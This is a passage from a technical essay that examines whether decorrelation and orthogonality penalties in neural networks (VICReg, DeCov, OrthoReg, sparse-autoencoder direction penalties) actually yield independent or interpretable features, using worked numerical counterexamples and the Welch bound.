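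Comon's decomposition explains the increase. Cardoso points out that an invertible linear map leaves J(z) unchanged, so only the covariance term and the separate negentropies can change. Here the covariance term falls by 0.144. But sums and differences tend to be closer to Gaussian than the units that go into them, and the separate negentropies fall by 0.575 in total, which raises the total correlation by the same amount. (Strictly, negentropy is infinite for units with only a few possible values. Adding a tiny amount of noise makes it finite and barely affects the other figures.)

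The same step works as intended on near-duplicates. If a and b have a correlation of 0.99, taking their sum and difference reduces the total correlation from 0.66 to 0.03 nats. Removing correlation is therefore a good way to reduce gross redundancy, but it doesn't reliably make mildly correlated units independent.

### Applying the penalty after a nonlinear projector

The best reply to these examples is that many networks apply the penalty to different units from the ones people later use. VICReg and Barlow Twins pass the units through a small network called the projector and penalise correlations in its output. After training, engineers discard the projector and keep the units that fed into it. Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun (2022) argue in *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations* that the penalty makes these units pairwise independent,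 not just uncorrelated.

The simplest case Mialon and colleagues consider is a projector that computes L nonlinear functions of each unit separately. The penalty can detect nonlinear dependence because it acts on covariances between functions of the units, such as x² and x² − 1. Mialon and colleagues show that the squared covariances between the functions of unit i and those of unit j add up to an established measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). If the functions are rich enough, HSIC is zero only when the two units are independent. They use many random functions to approach that richness, and keep VICReg's variance term to prevent dead units. They also show that the nonlinearity is essential, since a random linear projector achieves only decorrelation.

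In practice, projectors also mix the units, and Mialon and colleagues state a theorem for networks that alternate wide, random linear layers with nonlinear functions. They work backwards from the output. The penalty makes the outputs of the linear layer before the last nonlinearity pairwise independent. If that layer is wide enough to count as orthogonal (in effect, a rotation), they say, a theorem of Comon's ensures that its inputs are pairwise independent too.

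Comon's theorem does not support this last step. As So states it, the theorem concerns a rotation of independent units that are neither Gaussian nor constant. The rotated units are pairwise independent only if the rotation does nothing except reorder the units and flip their signs, which a random layer almost never does. As a counterexample to the step, suppose a layer rotates its inputs by 45 degrees and its outputs are two independent units, s and t, each equal to plus or minus 1. Up to scale, the inputs are then s + t and s − t, which have 0.693 nats of mutual information. This doesn't affect the result for projectors that treat each unit separately, because they have no linear layer.

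For ordinary projectors, the evidence must therefore come more from experiments. Mialon and colleagues trained image networks with 2,048 units using several methods and measured HSIC on small subsets of the units. The table gives the average dependence and the share of pairs that passed a statistical test of independence.

| Training method | Covariance or correlation penalty | Average HSIC | Pairs judged independent |
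|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | yes | 0.30 | 38% |
| VICReg | yes | 0.39 | 34% |
| SimCLR | no | 0.40 | 36% |
| DINO | no | 0.38 | 35% |
| Supervised (trained on labels) | no | 0.20 | 33% |

About two thirds of the pairs failed the test even with a penalty. The supervised network had the lowest average dependence despite having no penalty, and the share of independent pairs barely differed between methods. These results are weak support for the word "enforces" in the paper's title.

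Comparisons between projectors fit the theory better. HSIC was lower with wider projectors than with narrower ones, and lower with random projectors than with learned ones. But adding layers raised HSIC, so a deeper projector is not a more thorough test of independence. Increasing the weight of the penalty didn't lower HSIC. The theorem does not cover learned projectors, which the best-performing methods use. Mialon and colleagues conjecture that these projectors stay close enough to their random starting point during training for the argument to still apply.

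Their clearest success was on a different task, recovering independent signals from mixtures. They used a linear map to unmix the signals, followed by a random projector that they redrew at every training step. On synthetic data, the recovered signals had a correlation of 0.999 with the true ones, compared with 0.807 after whitening alone. The method failed with a learned projector, and also when each mixture passed through a further nonlinear function. In the nonlinear case, the correlation was 0.85 on synthetic signals and 0.87 on audio, whereas Anica, a method that trains for joint independence, reached 0.98 and 0.99. Whitening alone did better than the penalty on the audio, at 0.90.

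The linear case is easier. By So's version of Comon's theorem, pairwise independence implies joint independence if the true signals are jointly independent and not Gaussian, and only a rotation remains to be found. Without those assumptions it does not, as the coins show. HSIC is zero for every pair of the three coin units, so a projector that treats each unit separately would leave them unchanged.

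A projector that mixes units could detect the exclusive-or, since one of its outputs could combine A and B and correlate with another that copies the third unit. But when every output is a function of all the units, the outputs share inputs and cannot be completely decorrelated. Mialon and colleagues give this as the likely reason for their failure on nonlinear mixtures. With such a projector, the correlation penalty can stay above zero even if the units are jointly independent.

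Measurements of joint dependence on the image networks agree with this. Joint dependence fell early in training but soon levelled off under every method, though at a lower level for Barlow Twins and VICReg. Mialon and colleagues conclude that the penalty "seems to enforce pairwise independence only". Some autoencoders are instead trained to reduce an estimate of total correlation, which is at least the right quantity to target. But even zero total correlation would not establish premise 5, because nonlinear functions of the data can be jointly independent and still mix the true factors, as Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*.

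## Four meanings of orthogonal features

Premise 4 moves from a diagonal covariance matrix to pairwise orthogonal features. Two vectors are orthogonal, or perpendicular, if their inner product is zero, so the truth of the premise depends on which vectors one compares. They could be the units' activation vectors, the units' directions or, for Li and colleagues, the fingerprint tokens of a single recording. Authors call features orthogonal when any of these four properties holds:

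| Property | Condition for features i and j |
|---|---|
| Zero covariance | E[(zᵢ − μᵢ)(zⱼ − μⱼ)] = 0 |
| Zero average product | E[zᵢzⱼ] = 0 |
| Perpendicular on every input | ⟨fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x)⟩ = 0 for each input x |
| Perpendicular directions | ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ = 0 |

E is the average over all inputs, zᵢ is the activation of unit i, μᵢ is its mean, and wᵢ is its direction. In the third row, the features are vectors, and fᵢ(x) is the value of feature i on input x.

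If the covariance matrix is diagonal, different units have zero covariance, so their centred activation vectors are perpendicular. Premise 4 is true in that sense. The other three properties need further assumptions, and Li and colleagues conflate all four in their argument.

### Subtracting the mean

The covariance of two units is their average product minus the product of their means:

Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = E[zᵢzⱼ] − μᵢμⱼ.

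Zero covariance and zero average product are therefore equivalent if at least one of the means is zero. If both means are nonzero, a pair of units can't have both properties. The tomato units have an average product of 11.2 and means that multiply to 8, so their covariance is 11.2 − 8 = 3.2. The cosine of the angle between their activation vectors is 0.93 before centring (the raw cosine) and 0.8 after centring.

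For example, suppose two units each have activation 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest. If they fire independently, their covariance is 0. Both fire on p² of the inputs, so the average product of their activations is p², while each unit's average squared activation is p. The cosine between their uncentred activation vectors is therefore p²/p = p. At p = 0.5, the vectors are 60 degrees apart, although neither unit carries any information about the other.

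If the two units never fire together, which is possible for p up to 0.5, their average product and raw cosine are both 0. But the covariance is −p² and each variance is p(1 − p), so the correlation is −p/(1 − p). At p = 0.5, exactly one unit fires on each input and the correlation is −1. The penalty P for this pair is 2, as high as for two identical units, even though the units in this pair never fire together.

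This is reasonable for avoiding redundancy, because either unit can be used to predict the other, but less so for learning a separate detector for each kind of thing. For example, with ten perfect detectors for the digits 0 to 9, each firing on a tenth of the images, every pair has a correlation of −1/9, so P is 1.11 instead of 0. The log-determinant penalty, −½ log det R, is infinite, because the ten activations always add up to 1 and any nine of them determine the tenth. Yet each detector would pass all three tests of interpretability if the network used it in the obvious way.

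Centring hardly matters for units that rarely fire. At p = 0.01, two units that never fire together have a correlation of −0.0101. *MetaSAEs* (2026) reports correlations for about 209 million pairs of units in a sparse autoencoder trained on the language model GPT-2 large. About 75.7% of the pairs had a negative correlation, with a median of −0.0005. Two units that each fire on one input in 2,000, and never together, would have that correlation. The strongest positive correlations were around 0.13, so a squared penalty would act mainly on the few pairs that tend to fire together.

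A network that can choose its units' offsets could satisfy a penalty on average products without making any two units less correlated. In the tomato example, subtracting 3.6 from all of unit 1's activations and 2 from all of unit 2's changes their means to −1.6 and 2. The product of the means, −3.2, cancels the covariance of 3.2, so the average product is 0, but the correlation is still 0.8.

Published penalties of this kind often have "decorrelation" or "covariance" in their names. In *Clustering-Friendly Representation Learning via Instance Discrimination and Feature Decorrelation*, Tao, Takagi and Nakata (2021) train image networks, then cluster the outputs with a standard algorithm. They collect each unit's activations over a batch into a vector and penalise inner products between these vectors. Their formulas don't subtract the mean. The simpler of their two penalties is smallest when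 the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The other, which they call the feature decorrelation constraint, is lower the more each vector's similarity to itself exceeds its similarity to the others.

That second penalty keeps falling as an inner product drops below zero. For two vectors of length 1, it is lowest when one is the negative of the other, which makes the two units completely redundant. The problem shrinks with more units, because 100 vectors cannot all be negatives of one another, and the best arrangement gives every pair a cosine of −1/99. Both penalties improved clustering. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 82.8% with the simpler penalty and to 81.5% with the other.

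In *Dense Feature Learning via Linear Structure Preservation in Medical Data*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use both centred and uncentred products in one loss. Their orthogonality term first scales each unit to mean 0 and variance 1, so it penalises correlation. Their spectral term uses the matrix of average products without centring, which they call the empirical covariance matrix. When the spectral term is at its minimum, the average product of any two different units is zero and all units have the same average square.

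The two terms can conflict. If two units each have a mean of 0.5 and an average square of 1, each has a variance of 0.75. The spectral term pushes their average product towards 0, which would give them a covariance of −0.25 and a correlation of −1/3. The orthogonality term penalises that correlation. Both terms can reach zero only if at most one unit has a non-zero mean. Centring the units before computing the spectral term would remove the conflict.

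The coding rate of Yu and colleagues also doesn't subtract the mean, since its formula uses plain sums of products over the examples. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a mean of zero, but their proof has a larger problem with what they average over.

### Averages and single inputs

The inner product of two tokens multiplies only matching coordinates and sums the results, and requiring its average to be zero is a single condition. If each token has 128 coordinates, requiring zero covariance between every coordinate of one and every coordinate of the other is 128 × 128 = 16,384 conditions.

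A zero average doesn't make the tokens perpendicular either. Let v be a fixed vector of length 1, let token 1 be sv and let token 2 be tv, where s and t are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. The tokens are equal on half the recordings and opposite on the other half. Their inner product, st, averages 0 but is always 1 or −1, so they are never perpendicular.

This example meets the proof's requirement of mean zero, and the tokens are even statistically independent. It breaks only the Gaussian assumption, but the tokens would still lie along the same line on every recording if s and t were independent Gaussian variables with mean 0. Li and colleagues therefore can't infer ⟨f′ᵢ, f′ⱼ⟩ ≈ 0 on single recordings from a diagonal matrix of average inner products.

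Perpendicular tokens can also have correlated lengths. Let e₁ and e₂ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let the tokens be se₁ and se₂, where s is a positive number that varies between recordings, such as the overall strength of the signal. The inner product of the tokens is zero on every recording, but their lengths are perfectly correlated because both equal s, so a doctor looking at the two tokens would see the same quantity twice.

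So it matters whether the diversity loss works on each recording separately or on averages over a batch. As Li and colleagues write it, the loss is per recording, because the formula contains only F′, the tokens of one recording, and has no average over the data, whereas their reconstruction loss explicitly includes one. The constant c also fits this reading, since Li and colleagues divide by the number of tokens rather than the number of examples, as Yu and colleagues do.

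Within a single recording, the conclusion of Lemma 3.2 still holds, but it needs a different proof. Hadamard's inequality applies directly to the tokens' inner products, which requires no covariance matrix, Gaussian assumption or zero mean. But this argument no longer connects to the total correlation in premise 1, which measures how tokens vary together across recordings. For example, the tokens se₁ and se₂, where s varies across recordings, are completely dependent but always perpendicular.

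Averaging the inner products over a batch before taking the determinant would make the loss match the proof better. But it would also treat sv and tv as ideal, whereas the per-recording loss penalises them as heavily as identical tokens.

The per-recording loss also does not prevent features from staying constant. If token 1 is e₁ on every recording, token 2 is e₂ and so on, the diversity loss is as low as it can be for tokens of length 1, but the tokens carry no information. Only the reconstruction loss rules this out. A less extreme case is harder to exclude. Let token 1 be 10e₁ + se₃ and token 2 be 10e₂ + se₃, where e₃ is perpendicular to both e₁ and e₂, and s is 1 or −1 equally often. The cosine of the angle between the tokens is 1/101, so they are nearly perpendicular on every recording. After subtracting their averages, however, both tokens equal se₃, so they vary identically across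 recordings.

Li and colleagues prove a benefit of perpendicular tokens directly from the inner products within one recording. Suppose a weighted sum of a token's coordinates must give a chosen value for each token. If the coordinates are noisy, the worst-case variance of the sum is the noise variance divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products. For two tokens of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8, that eigenvalue is 0.2, so the worst-case variance is five times as high as for perpendicular tokens. This is a good reason to want tokens that point in different directions, but it has no bearing on whether each token captures a separate factor.

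### Activations and weights

In a later proof, meant to show that several tokens can reconstruct a signal better than one, Li and colleagues introduce the basis vectors w₁ to w_k as the encoder's weights. They then cite Lemma 3.2 as a constraint that makes these vectors orthogonal. But the lemma is about tokens, and uncorrelated or perpendicular outputs don't require perpendicular weights. Perpendicular weights are also unnecessary for the proof, because the reconstruction error depends only on the subspace that the vectors span, and two directions 10 degrees apart span the same plane as two perpendicular ones.

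In a layer of linear units, the activations are z = Wx, where x is the vector of inputs and the rows of W are the units' reading directions.

1. Subtracting the means gives z − μ_z = W(x − μ_x).
2. The covariance matrix of the units is the average of (z − μ_z)(z − μ_z)ᵀ, which equals the average of W(x − μ_x)(x − μ_x)ᵀWᵀ.
3. W is the same for every input, so it can be moved outside the average: Cov(z) = W Cov(x) Wᵀ.

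The covariance of units i and j is therefore wᵢᵀ Cov(x) wⱼ, whereas the inner product of their directions is wᵢᵀwⱼ. The two are proportional for every choice of directions only if Cov(x) is a multiple of the identity matrix. *Neural Random Projection* (2020) relies on this special case when it argues that a layer with uncorrelated inputs needs an orthogonal weight matrix to keep its outputs uncorrelated. For that argument to hold, the inputs must also have equal variances. If two uncorrelated inputs have variances 1 and 4, the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) give units with a correlation of −0.6.

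If W is the identity matrix, each unit copies one input. When the two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the units do too, so P is 0.72. The directions are still perpendicular, so a direction penalty is zero.

To remove the correlation one can use a whitening matrix. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that W whitens the inputs if WᵀW is the inverse of Cov(x). Infinitely many matrices meet this condition, but only one is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, namely Cov(x)^(−1/2). It also keeps the outputs as close as possible to the original inputs, in total squared distance. For the two inputs above it is

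| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.186 | −0.395 |
| Unit 2 | −0.395 | 1.186 |

Each unit mostly copies one input and subtracts some of the other. The cosine between the two directions is −0.6, an angle of about 127 degrees. The units are uncorrelated because their directions are not perpendicular, so a direction penalty would make the units more correlated.

The gap can be even wider with nonlinear units. The units x and x² − 1 from the previous section are uncorrelated, but they depend on the same input along the same direction, so the cosine between their directions is 1.

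The angle between directions also depends on the scale of each input. Suppose two units read the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Switching the second input from centimetres to millimetres makes its values ten times larger, so the directions must change to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) to compute the same activations. Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.98, but the activations and their correlation stay the same. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines orthogonality using an inner product computed from the learned directions instead of the ordinary one.

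One reason designers penalise directions is that it takes less computation than penalising correlated activations. Rodríguez, Gonzàlez and colleagues (2016) introduced the direction penalty OrthoReg in *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations*. For an image network with 110 layers, they counted about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations for DeCov, which needs the activations, and 3.4 × 10⁸ for OrthoReg, which needs only the weights. They also point out that two units with the same weights always fire together. A direction penalty therefore does discourage exact duplicates, but it doesn't follow that units with perpendicular weights fire independently.

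Rodríguez and colleagues obscure this difference by calling the cosine between two weight vectors a correlation, noting that cosine and correlation are equal if each vector has mean zero. But that would be a correlation across the units' weights, whereas the correlation between two units' activations is taken across inputs. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) similarly describes cosine similarity between the writing directions of a sparse autoencoder as "model-centric" and unable to capture behaviour that depends on the data.

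Rodríguez and colleagues also argue that a penalty should not apply to negative cosines. Their preferred version of OrthoReg pushes two directions apart when the angle between them is small and has almost no effect beyond 90 degrees. In their test on handwritten digits, it gave a lower error rate than the version that penalises squared cosines.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) helps explain why opposite directions can be useful. It trained small networks to store four features in two dimensions. Two features that were always active together, and so had the strongest positive correlation, tended to get perpendicular directions, with a cosine of 0. Two features that were never active together tended to get opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, so that both could use one line without interfering. A squared-cosine penalty would discourage opposite directions, whereas the preferred version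 of OrthoReg would allow them.

Each unit in a sparse autoencoder has one direction for reading from the layer and another for writing to it, so orthogonality can also mean that each unit's reading direction is perpendicular to every other unit's writing direction. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises departures from this. If the penalty succeeds, writing one feature to the layer doesn't change the readings of the others.

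Reading directions can separate two features even when their writing directions are not perpendicular. For example, the writing directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, but the reading directions (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) each give 1 for their own feature and 0 for the other. This property is useful for changing one feature at a time, but it does not limit how often two features occur together.

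### When both properties hold

If there are as many linear units as inputs and no unit's direction is zero, only principal component analysis (PCA) gives both uncorrelated activations and perpendicular directions. PCA uses the eigenvectors of Cov(x) as its directions.

1. Since the units are uncorrelated, wⱼᵀ Cov(x) wᵢ = 0 for every j other than i. The vector Cov(x)wᵢ is therefore perpendicular to all the other n − 1 directions.
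2. In n dimensions, the vectors perpendicular to n − 1 mutually perpendicular directions form a single line. The direction wᵢ lies on that line, because it is perpendicular to the others too.
3. Cov(x)wᵢ is therefore a multiple of wᵢ, which makes wᵢ an eigenvector of Cov(x).

If all the eigenvalues differ, this determines the directions except for their order, sign and length. The PCA whitening described by Kessy and colleagues uses the same directions and scales them so that each unit has a variance of 1.

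For the two inputs with a correlation of 0.6, the directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the units compute the sum and the difference of the inputs. If the inputs are the redness and size of a tomato, each scaled to variance 1, one unit measures "red and large" and the other "redder than its size would suggest". Neither measures a single factor. The identity matrix would give one unit for redness and one for size, but the correlation penalty rules it out. Requiring both orthogonal weights and uncorrelated outputs determines the directions here, but only from the variances and covariances of the inputs, which needn't reflect the factors a person would recognise.

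The proof depends on W being square. With fewer units than inputs, Cov(x)wᵢ can have a component outside the span of the units' directions, so step 2 fails. For example, suppose three uncorrelated inputs have variances 1, 2 and 3, and two units have directions (1, 1, 1) and (1, −2, 1). The inner product of the directions is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the covariance of the units is 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. Yet neither direction is an eigenvector of Cov(x), since the only eigenvectors lie along the three input axes. An encoder that compresses its inputs can therefore have orthogonal directions and uncorrelated units without performing PCA.

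The directions can't all be perpendicular when there are more units than inputs. This is usual for sparse autoencoders, which may have many times more units than the layer has dimensions. Suppose 16,000 directions of length 1 lie in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The matrix of their inner products has at most 1,000 non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to 16,000, so the squares of the eigenvalues add up to at least 256,000. The squares of the matrix's entries have the same sum. The diagonal contributes 16,000, which leaves at least 240,000 for the other entries, the cosines between different directions. Their root-mean-square is therefore at least 0.031, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees.

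Directions in a large layer can therefore be made almost orthogonal, and *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) aims for this. It penalises the sum of the squared inner products between the writing directions of a sparse autoencoder.

### Which penalty targets which property

Oursland lists a correlation penalty and a direction penalty as separate terms, but uses only the correlation penalty in the experiments. The optional direction term is ‖WᵀW − I‖², the sum of the matrix's squared entries. With 64 units and 784 inputs, this term can't reach zero, but it equals ‖WWᵀ − I‖², which compares the units' directions, plus a constant 720. Other papers are less explicit about what they penalise, and the names they give their penalties don't reliably show it, so the table sorts the penalties by what their formulas compute.

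| Penalty | Name or description in the paper | Property it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Cogswell and colleagues, DeCov | decorrelation | zero covariance |
| Bardes and colleagues, covariance term of VICReg | covariance | zero covariance |
| Oursland, main penalty | decorrelation | zero correlation |
| Zhang and colleagues, batch-wise term | orthogonality | zero correlation |
| Zhang and colleagues, spectral term | covariance | zero average product and equal average squares |
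| Tao and colleagues, simpler penalty | orthogonality | zero average product |
| Tao and colleagues, second penalty | decorrelation | low or negative average product |
| Yu and colleagues, coding rate of the whole dataset | coding rate | zero average product |
| Li and colleagues, diversity loss | orthogonality, independence | perpendicular tokens on every input |
| Rodríguez and colleagues, squared version | decorrelation | perpendicular reading directions |
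| Rodríguez and colleagues, preferred version | decorrelation | reading directions at 90 degrees or more |
| Oursland, optional term | orthogonality | perpendicular reading directions |
| *Superposition Without Interference?* | almost orthogonality | nearly perpendicular writing directions |
| *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* | orthogonality | each reading direction perpendicular to the other units' writing directions |

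## How close a penalty brings correlations to zero

Hadamard's inequality identifies the best possible correlation matrix, but a trained network usually doesn't reach it. The main loss may be lower when units are correlated, and the training program estimates correlations from only one batch of inputs at a time. Some layers also have too many units for all of them to be uncorrelated. Direction penalties have a similar limit. In a large sparse autoencoder, the best set of directions is hardly more orthogonal than a random one.

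### The trade-off with the main loss

Suppose a network has two units with correlation r, and its main loss is (r − 0.8)², which is lowest at r = 0.8. For two units, the penalty P is 2r². If the penalty has weight λ, the total loss is (r − 0.8)² + 2λr², which is lowest at r = 0.8 / (1 + 2λ).

| Weight λ | Correlation at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.7998 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.04 |
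| 100 | 0.004 |

No finite weight brings the correlation to zero, because the slope of P is 4r, which vanishes at r = 0, while the main loss still decreases there as r increases. The log-determinant penalty has the same weakness, since its slope for two units, r / (1 − r²), is also zero at r = 0. With either penalty, the correlation can be exactly zero at the optimum only if the main loss has zero slope there. A penalty on the absolute value of the correlation can bring it to exactly zero, because its slope does not vanish near zero. In this example, (r − 0.8)² + 2λ|r| is lowest at r = 0 once λ is at least 0.8.

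Li and colleagues give their diversity loss a weight of 0.0001. How weak this makes the penalty depends on the sizes of the diversity and reconstruction losses. With eight tokens of length 1 in 128 dimensions, and the precision ε set to 1, the diversity loss is −2.4 if all the tokens are identical and −11.3 if they are all perpendicular. After weighting, the difference is about 0.0009. Replacing perpendicular tokens with identical ones would therefore lower the total loss if it reduced the reconstruction loss by 0.001.

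Adding the diversity loss to the reconstruction loss raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 50.5 to 51.8 on a set of brain recordings, but this score doesn't measure the angles between tokens. Another result suggests that the tokens were not orthogonal in the sense the argument requires. Accuracy on heart recordings fell from 74.0% to 66.4% when the number of tokens rose from eight to ten, which the paper attributes to redundancy among the tokens. Ten tokens can easily be perpendicular in the 256 dimensions used for that test, so if this explanation is right, either the penalty failed to make them perpendicular or perpendicular tokens can still be redundant.

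With a covariance penalty, the effective weight also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the squared covariances by 10,000, so with a weight that suits one dataset, the penalty may overwhelm the main loss on another. DeCov, the covariance penalty from 2015, has this problem, and *FD-Loss* (2026) reports that it made training diverge on tabular data whose columns had not been put on a common scale. *FD-Loss* instead divides each unit's activations by their overall length before comparing units, which keeps every entry of the matrix between −1 and 1.

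Both methods are promoted mainly for improving network performance, not for how small they make the correlations. Cogswell (2016), in *Understanding Representations and Reducing their Redundancy in Deep Networks*, judged DeCov mainly by overfitting, the gap between performance on training data and on held-out data. DeCov reduced that gap, and it beat dropout (randomly switching off units during training) in some experiments but not others. *FD-Loss* beat dropout on 13 of 20 datasets (65%), with gains of up to 5.35 percentage points. If the two were equally likely to win on each dataset, FD-Loss would still win on at least 13 about 13% of the time.

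### Noise from the batch

Even if the true correlations are zero, the correlations estimated from a batch will not be. For example, two independent units, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, will still have a nonzero estimated correlation.

1. Their estimated correlation on N inputs is roughly the average of N products, one for each input.
2. Each product has mean 0. Because the units are independent, its variance is 1 × 1 = 1.
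3. Averaging N independent products divides the variance by N, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 1/√N.

When the means and variances are estimated, N becomes N − 1. The table shows the result for a layer of 64 independent units, whose correlation matrix has 64 × 63 = 4,032 off-diagonal entries.

| Inputs used for the estimate | Typical chance correlation | Expected P for 64 units |
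|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.18 | 130 |
| 128 | 0.089 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.40 |
| 60,000 | 0.004 | 0.07 |

During training, the penalty also acts on these chance correlations. Most of this effect cancels out over many batches because each batch has different chance correlations. Some of it can remain if the units are dependent, because the variance in step 2 is then the average of zᵢ²zⱼ², which may not be 1. For redness x and the uncorrelated feature x² − 1, scaled to variance 1, this average is 5. Their estimated correlation in a batch of 128 is typically around 0.2, so the penalty slightly discourages this pair.

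Small batches don't always discourage nonlinear dependence, though. The sum and difference of two plus-or-minus-1 units are completely uncorrelated but strongly dependent. One of them is always zero, so the average of zᵢ²zⱼ² is 0 and the batch noise almost disappears. The noise therefore favours them over independent units.

### What Oursland's ablation measured

Oursland trained the 64-unit layer for 100 epochs (passes through the data), with batches of 128, a penalty weight of 1 and three random starts. The penalty cut the sum of squared off-diagonal correlations from 1,875 to 29, which left a typical correlation of 0.085.

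The remaining 29 is close to the 32 that independent units would give in a single batch of 128. The training program computes correlations within batches, but Oursland doesn't state whether the 29 comes from one batch or the whole dataset. If it comes from one batch, nearly all of it could be sampling noise, and the true correlations could be much smaller than 0.085. If it comes from all 60,000 training images, noise adds less than 0.1 to the total and the correlations are real.

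A further run favours the first reading but doesn't settle the matter. When Oursland removed the main loss and kept only the variance and correlation terms, the sum was 28. If the correlations had remained because they were useful for the main loss, removing that loss should have lowered the sum. A shared noise level would explain why the sum barely changed, but so would some limit on what a single layer of this kind can compute.

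Measuring the trained layer on 10,000 new images would show more clearly how much real correlation remains, because chance correlations would then add only about 0.4 to the sum. Another way is to estimate each covariance on two separate batches and multiply the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so the product on average equals the true squared covariance, without the upward bias from squaring a single noisy estimate.

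The total loss cannot replace such a measurement. Oursland compared two standard optimisers, Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent. At the highest learning rate, Adam reached a loss of −1,420 and gradient descent only −967, but a simple classifier using the units' outputs was about equally accurate in both cases (93.1% and 93.5%). Oursland leaves open why the lower loss did not improve the features.

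The scale of the activations probably explains the difference of 453. The variance term is minus the sum of the units' log variances, so it keeps falling as the activations grow, even though the correlations stay the same. If that term accounts for the whole difference, the typical activation is about 34 times larger with Adam.

### When there are more units than inputs

Oursland's 64 units took 784 pixels as input, so they could all be uncorrelated. The n units of a linear layer with d inputs can't all be uncorrelated if n is greater than d. The eigenvalue argument used earlier for 16,000 directions also gives the smallest possible penalty in this case. R has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to n, so its squared entries add up to at least n²/d. The diagonal contributes n of this, so P is at least n²/d − n. With 100 units and ten inputs, P can't fall below 900, which corresponds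 to a typical correlation of 0.30.

Nonlinear units can avoid the limit, as the Hermite polynomials of a single variable do, but whether a particular network can do so depends on the functions available to it. Consider a layer of rectified linear units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset, or zero if that total is negative. With only one input, every unit either never decreases or never increases as the input grows. Any two units whose outputs vary across the data are therefore positively correlated if they change in the same direction and negatively correlated if they change in opposite directions, so they cannot be uncorrelated, whatever the penalty's weight.

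With one more layer, the network can add the rectified versions of x and −x to get |x|, which is uncorrelated with x if the distribution of x is symmetric around zero. The penalty on these two units is then zero, even though both are computed from the same input.

### The Welch bound for directions

The same limit applies to direction penalties, with cosines in place of correlations. Language models represent far more features than they have dimensions, as *Spectral Superposition* (2026) points out, so the features' directions overlap and changing one feature disturbs others. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the sum of the squared cosines is at least n²/d − n. Dividing by the number of ordered pairs gives the Welch bound on the mean squared cosine:

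mean squared cosine ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

The sparse autoencoder in *Superposition Without Interference?* has 65,536 writing directions in a layer of 2,304 dimensions. The lower bound on their mean squared cosine is 63,232 / (2,304 × 65,535), or about 0.00042. Random directions have a mean squared cosine of 1/d, or about 0.00043. Even a perfect direction penalty could therefore reduce the mean squared cosine by only 3.5% compared with random directions, increasing the typical angle from 88.81 to 88.83 degrees. This maximum reduction is roughly d/n, so it shrinks as the number of directions grows.

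Trained directions are not random, however, and a penalty can reduce their correlations by more. To save computation, the training program in *Superposition Without Interference?* draws 1,024 directions at each step and penalises the squared cosines within that group. For random directions these would add up to about 227, counting each pair once, and no dictionary can bring the average over all draws below 219. A large fall is therefore possible only if the directions start out more correlated than random ones. In the experiment, the measured sum was highest without a penalty and fell as the weight increased from 0.000001 to 0.0001.

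Sets that reach the Welch bound are called tight frames. In a tight frame, the squared inner products of the n directions with any vector of length 1 add up to n/d, so the set covers every direction equally. One example is three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Every pair has a cosine of −0.5, so the mean squared cosine is 0.25, which is the bound for n = 3 and d = 2. The penalty is at its minimum, but no two of the directions are perpendicular.

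Directions can cover a space evenly and still include duplicates. Four lines in a plane at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees form a tight frame, but so do two copies of one direction and two copies of its perpendicular. The squared cosines add up to 4 in both cases. A squared direction penalty therefore gives the same value to four different units as to two pairs of identical ones, even though removing duplicates is a main reason for using it.

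In an early test of OrthoReg, Rodríguez and colleagues applied both versions of the penalty to random vectors in a plane. The squared version spaced the vectors less evenly than the version that mostly ignores negative cosines. They attribute this to vectors in opposite quadrants influencing each other under the squared version. Another reason is probably that the squared penalty can be as low for duplicate directions as for evenly spaced ones.

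Rodríguez and colleagues prefer the penalty log(1 + e^(10(c − 1))) for a pair with cosine c. It pushes hardest against identical directions and only about 1% as hard at 60 degrees, so in effect it penalises near-duplicates. They also tested this penalty and the squared one on the weights of three large image networks. Both increased the smallest angles between units, but by less in layers with more outputs than inputs, where the preferred penalty did much better than the squared one.

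For some purposes the worst pair matters more than the average. *Superposition Without Interference?* restates a theorem about vectors that are weighted sums of at most K directions from a dictionary. If the largest cosine between any two directions, ignoring its sign, is μ, each such vector has only one representation of this kind as long as

K < ½(1 + 1/μ).

The autoencoder uses K = 20. If all its cosines were as small as the Welch bound allows, μ would be 0.0205 and the theorem would cover sums of up to 24 directions. But among the two billion pairs in a random dictionary of this size, the largest cosine would be about 0.13, which guarantees uniqueness only up to K = 4. The mean squared cosine is nearly the same in both dictionaries. Drawing 1,024 directions at a time also makes it slow to correct one bad pair, because the program draws any given pair together only about once in 4,100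 steps. (Representations may still be unique when the theorem doesn't apply.)

### Random concepts that look orthogonal

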